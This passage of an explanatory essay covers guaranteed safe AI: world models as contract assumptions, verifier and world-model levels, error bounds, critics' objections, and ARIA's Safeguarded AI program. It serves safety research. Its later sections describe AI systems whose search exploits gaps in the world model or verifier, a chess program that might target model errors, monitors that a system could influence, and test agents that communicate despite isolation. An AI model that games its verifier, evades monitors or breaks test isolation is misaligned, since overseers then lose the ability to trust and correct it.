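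Dalrymple and colleagues don't require the verifier to produce a proof. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and a proved upper limit on the probability of failure at level 9. They consider level 8 or higher necessary for a strong guarantee. Their example tasks range from translating programs between two languages to stabilizing the climate.

### The world model as an assumption

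Such a guarantee has the form of a contract in which the AI system is the component and the safety specification is the guarantee G. The assumption A contains every behavior in which the world responds to the system's actions as the world model allows. If the world does something the model excludes, the contract is vacuously satisfied, whatever the system does. The paper's example of translating C programs into Rust fits this form most closely. Its world model consists of conditions on the program's inputs and a list of what an attacker can do.

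A probabilistic world model corresponds less exactly to a contract's assumption. An ordinary contract sorts behaviors into those that satisfy the assumption and those that don't, while a probabilistic model may allow nearly every behavior and only make some unlikely. A single event therefore rarely settles whether the assumption was true. If a model gives a power line a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on any day, a failure tomorrow doesn't refute it, but ten failures in a month almost certainly would.

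The definition also permits several world models at once, and the calculated risk depends on how engineers combine them. Suppose they can't decide between two models of a power grid, one in which the AI system's plan never causes a blackout and one in which it causes a blackout with a probability of 50%. If they consider the second model 1% likely and take the weighted average, the risk is 0.5%. If they put both models in a set without weights, the verifier has to assume the worse one, and the risk is 50%. Both methods fit the definition, so a reader can't interpret the final figure without knowing which one the engineers used.

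Where feasible, the world model should also be a deliberate overapproximation, including everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. The F-16's terrain profile did this when it treated a peak off to one side as straight ahead. Overapproximation enlarges A, so the guarantee covers more of the real world, but the verifier has more to rule out and will reject some safe actions.

The world model should also cover every potential effect that matters for the specification, a requirement that ordinary contracts do not have. The proof for the racing car was valid for a hallway without reflections, so it would not have qualified as a guarantee by this standard, though only someone who had thought of reflections could have noticed that the model omitted them.

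### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | What a reviewer can examine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the implementation | Very little |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions |
| 2 | A learned model that generates probabilistic causal models | Whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists already accept |
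| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited | Every part of the model |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | The proof and the physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in all possible worlds | The specification and the proof |

Levels 0 and 5, the two ends of the scale, both lack a world model. At Level 0, the system depends on unwritten assumptions, while at Level 5 the assumption A contains every possible behavior and so can't be false. Few useful properties hold in every possible world, but one system can mix levels, using strict models for its engineered parts and weaker ones for its interactions with people.

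Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing the model by hand for settings that engineers know or control. They place this approach at Level 4 or 5 and cite the studies of the racing car and the taxiing aircraft as examples. However, the racing car's model fits only Level 3 by the definitions in the table. It was short and readable, and experts could audit all of it, but it assumed a perfect LiDAR and nobody had derived it from physics.

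More complex settings call for machine learning. A language model could write the world model as a probabilistic program (ordinary code that includes random choices), which people could then read. Another method, associated with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, keeps many theories T and weights each by its probability given the data D, written P(T | D). When theories that fit the past equally well disagree about a new situation, the disagreement is a warning. The weights usually can't be calculated exactly, so neural networks would have to approximate them.

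In the LessWrong discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a skeptic doubted that considering several likely theories would help much in new situations, because theories that all rely on the same misleading pattern will make the same wrong prediction. A defender replied that today's neural networks often give confident wrong answers because they rely on one pattern without accounting for the alternatives, but acknowledged that the practical benefit remains speculative until someone has a concrete algorithm.

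Outside guaranteed safe AI, "world model" usually means an internal representation that helps an AI system predict what comes next. Zou (2026), in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that such a model can predict well without providing assurance of safety. Learned models capture regularities in data, but the operating assumptions, limits on uncertainty and safety constraints often remain outside the model. Zou also stresses the difference between correlation and cause. For example, if human drivers slow down in fog, a model trained on their records might find few serious crashes in fog and predict that fog is safe. That prediction would fail for a car that did not slow down. An engineer therefore needs a model that can predict how safety changes when visibility falls and speed stays the same.

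Level 4 would not depend on such records. In a sound abstraction, every change that the laws of physics permit corresponds to a change permitted in the simpler model, so a proof about the simpler model carries over. The computation required would be immense. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the specification must also require the system to stay where current physical theories are known to be accurate. Part of the assumption then becomes a requirement on the system, much like the requirement that the robot leave the door free to open.

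### A bound that weakens with every step

Dalrymple and colleagues write that the designers' assumptions "may hold only part of the time", and a footnote offers a simple way to account for this. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification for n steps relative to the world model, and the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

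(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This is the probability that the model is right at every step. It is a lower limit, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm.

| Error probability per step, ε | Steps, n | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.00005 |
| One in a million | 10,000 | 0.99 |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 0.37 |
| One in 100 million | 1,000,000 | 0.99 |

A controller that makes ten decisions a second, like the racing car's, takes a million steps in about 28 hours. An error rate of one in a million per step would therefore not guarantee a better than even chance of operating continuously for a day without an error.

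The multiplication also requires the chance of an error to stay at or below ε at each step, given that the model has been right so far, a condition the footnote doesn't explicitly include. If ε is only an average rate of one in a million, every run of a million steps could contain exactly one error at a random step, and the lower limit on the probability of an error-free run would be 0 instead of 0.37.

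The footnote doesn't explain how to find ε. One way is to count errors. If engineers observe 3 million independent steps without an error, they can be 95% confident that ε is below one in a million, provided that the steps resemble those in operation. This condition assumes no distribution shift, but Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume that the distribution will shift, because they expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations.

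Counting also finds errors only in measured quantities. The racing car's LiDAR model looked accurate because the team left out the reflected rays when comparing it with real scans. An argument from physics could replace the count in some cases, but it would have to cover the sensors and the starting state as well as the equations of motion.

In an earlier post, *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple conceded that nobody will know enough about the world to prove that no unfortunate coincidence will cause a catastrophe. Dalrymple proposed proving limits on the probability of catastrophe instead. This aim is more modest, but the proved limit is still relative to the model, and ε has to come from another source.

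### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

Critics with experience of formal verification in engineering object that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. They cite the Perseverance rover, whose engineers verified properties of the landing software but not of the landing itself. By one estimate, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes these beliefs explicit.

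This reply is a good argument for writing assumptions down, since regulators and outside experts can then challenge them, but written assumptions can still be false. The designers of TCAS knew that their system relied on pilots following its advisories, yet the manuals gave the Tupolev's crew conflicting instructions.

A related objection is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. In 2022, researchers simulated a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Defenders answer that a verifier could, without simulating a body, reject every virus with a protein that might let it into a human cell, though it would also reject some useful gene therapies. This makes the problem much smaller, but the resulting guarantee covers only that way of causing harm. It would not cover, for example, someone inserting a dangerous sequence directly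 into a cell's DNA.

Human behavior is even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest leaving human behavior nondeterministic. The world model then lists what people might do, without probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe in every case.

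How useful a guarantee is depends on how much the world model allows to happen. If a pedestrian might step out 2 m ahead at any moment, a car with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s² is certain to stop in time only at speeds up to about 2.7 m/s, or 10 km/h. The problem is worse for a chatbot, because a reader might do almost anything after reading almost any text. If the world model allows all of these reactions, the verifier cannot approve any output. Some defenders of guaranteed safe AI therefore consider the approach unsuitable for chatbots.

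Critics also doubt that engineers could measure the starting state of a complex system in enough detail. The defenders have a good answer, since a proof can cover a whole range of starting states, as the racing car's did. But the computation needed grows rapidly with the number of quantities. Dividing a 20 cm range into 0.5 cm pieces gives 40 pieces, while dividing ten quantities equally finely gives 40¹⁰ combinations, or about 10 quadrillion. A commenter on Dalrymple's earlier post cited the state space as a reason to doubt that the method was feasible even in principle.

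Critics expected that AI would not help much to build world models until it was already dangerous. Defenders expected AI assistants to draft models and find counterexamples soon, with human experts checking the results. AI has since become much better at writing code and proofs, and sooner than some defenders predicted. But checking a draft model of a disease or an economy still requires real-world evidence, unlike checking a proof, which software can do at once.

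The LessWrong discussion focused on how capable the world model has to be. A skeptic used the example of an AI system that writes software. The world model would have to distinguish safe code from code with a hidden vulnerability, which might take nearly as much intelligence as writing the code. Being conservative wouldn't help, because a model that couldn't distinguish them would have to reject all code.

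A defender replied that the model only needs to predict what matters for the specification. Engineers can prove that a bridge withstands an earthquake of a given strength without modeling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without modeling its users. The skeptic accepted such cases but said that conventional tools already handle them, and that the approach needs a problem those tools can't solve but a model much simpler than the AI system can. The defender suggested using a detailed model of the human body, which does not yet exist, to check whether a new drug is harmful.

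Other critics note that advocates of the approach cite the dangers of very general AI systems to argue that guarantees matter, but cite narrow, well-understood domains to argue that they are feasible. Defenders respond that many narrow applications could together improve safety. Verified control of power grids and other infrastructure would limit the damage that a hostile person or AI system could do, even if no one can verify a general assistant. This is a reasonable case for the work, but it does not show that the approach can make advanced AI safe in general.

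### An AI system that searches for the model's gaps

An AI system that searches for good plans can make errors in the world model much more likely to matter. Suppose the model is wrong about one plan in a million, and the system compares ten million plans. The model's predictions will be wrong for about ten of them. If the model omits a drawback or danger in those ten, they may look better than all the others, in which case the system will choose one of them. The chosen plan is then almost certain to involve a wrong prediction, even though the error rate across all plans is still one in a million.

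This requires no hostile intent, and the synthesis program had none when it found the controller that blocks the door. It also means that ε depends on the policy as well as the world model. Engineers who measured ε under one policy can't assume the same value for another, especially one that searches harder.

The defender in the LessWrong discussion gave an example about chess. A network learns the rules, and engineers use statistics to bound the share of positions and moves it gets wrong. They then prove, relative to this learned model, that a chess program can't lose within a certain number of moves. The defender conceded that the program "might be targeting these errors". The proposed remedy is to compare each prediction with what happens on the board and to shut the program down, or switch it to a safe mode, at the first contradiction.

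This remedy works well in chess, because every wrong prediction about a move is visible on the board at once and a game is rarely lost on that move. If a drug causes cancer after ten years, the first observation that contradicts the model may be the cancer. A monitor also needs sensors that the AI system can't influence. Monitors like those on the underwater vehicle are calibrated on past runs, and a system that searches for gaps may produce runs unlike any of them.

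Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup for systems that nobody can safely switch off, such as the controller of a moving car. In their driving example, the backup has its own world model with weaker assumptions and a more limited specification. They also suggest approving a system for a short time and verifying it again before each extension.

Short periods make each proof easier, but they don't reduce the total risk by themselves. With ε at one in a million, a period of 10,000 steps has a lower limit of 0.99. After 100 such periods, the limit is back at 0.37. Renewal reduces that risk only if the engineers learn something between periods, for example that the model's predictions have started to drift.

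Another defense is to give the AI system less choice. If the verifier requires a proof that a solution is both correct and the only correct one, the system can only supply that solution or decline. Few practical problems have a single acceptable answer. Where there are many, engineers could limit how freely the system chooses among them, for example by having it choose at random. If one acceptable plan in 1,000 exploited an error in the model, a random choice would pick such a plan 0.1% of the time, while a system searching for such plans might pick one every time. But a random choice would give up much of the benefit of having a capable system.

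Tests of AI systems depend on similar assumptions. If an evaluator tests several AI agents that are meant to be isolated, but the agents find a way to communicate, the results don't show how each agent behaves on its own. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) treats a test environment's containment and its resemblance to the real world as explicit assumptions behind any claim about deployment. Under the paper's rule, such a claim can be only as strong as the weakest evidence it needs, so a realistic simulation can't make up for failed isolation.

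### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has backed work on these ideas with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI program began in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. The original plan was to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical work with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", which lets an output take effect only after verification.

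ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains the first change of course. ARIA had planned to fund a team to train specialized AI for modeling and proof. But Dalrymple came to expect that general models would acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway, so ARIA canceled the selection process shortly before applications closed. It moved the £18 million intended for this work to the program's software tools.

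ARIA later also dropped a planned second phase of applications in physical systems. According to the program's official page, *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and rapid progress had falsified it. This assumption about the program's environment mattered because a gatekeeper protects people only from AI systems that somebody places behind it.

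Nora Ammann, a coauthor of the 2024 paper, has since taken over as director. She set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, describing international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before. The plan starts with cybersecurity and leaves physical systems, such as power grids and medical devices, for later.

Software is a good place to start because its world model can be unusually complete. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), defines "pure cyber" attacks as those that work by sending bits through wires. Engineers can in principle describe all the behavior that such attacks exploit and prove that a program meets its specification. The proof still depends on assumptions about every layer beneath the program, from the compiler down to the processor, so ARIA wants to extend the proofs to those layers.

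The main obstacle to formal verification has been the labor it requires. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. AI reduces this labor, and nobody has to trust the AI system that finds a proof, because a small program can check it. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, general-purpose models produced verified programs from formal specifications for between 27% and 82% of tasks, depending on the programming language.

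As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects that people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. Suppose a proof has a 1% chance of containing a mistake, and its assumptions have an independent 10% chance of being false. The safety argument then has a 10.9% chance of failing, and perfect proof checking lowers this only to 10%. The program is therefore also funding tools that help people review assumptions, for instance by producing counterexamples and pointing out unstated conditions.

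Ammann lists another open problem that critics had raised. A customer or regulator needs to know that a proof belongs to the system in front of them. Cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a particular piece of software, but only if the hardware can be trusted to report which software is running.

In its call, ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may leave out real attacks, and assumptions may fail once a system is in use. It therefore provides for an independent team of attackers. In each eight-week cycle, the developers spend six weeks building and verifying a component, the attackers spend one week trying to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA has since announced eight projects with £22 million in funding.

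The call also excludes threats such as deceived employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels from pure cyber. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. For example, engineers might prove that the verified firewall Dalrymple proposed as a demonstration admits only messages with a valid key. If an attacker talks an employee into revealing the key, the firewall will admit the attacker's messages, even though the proof is still correct. ARIA leaves such attacks to other layers of defense.
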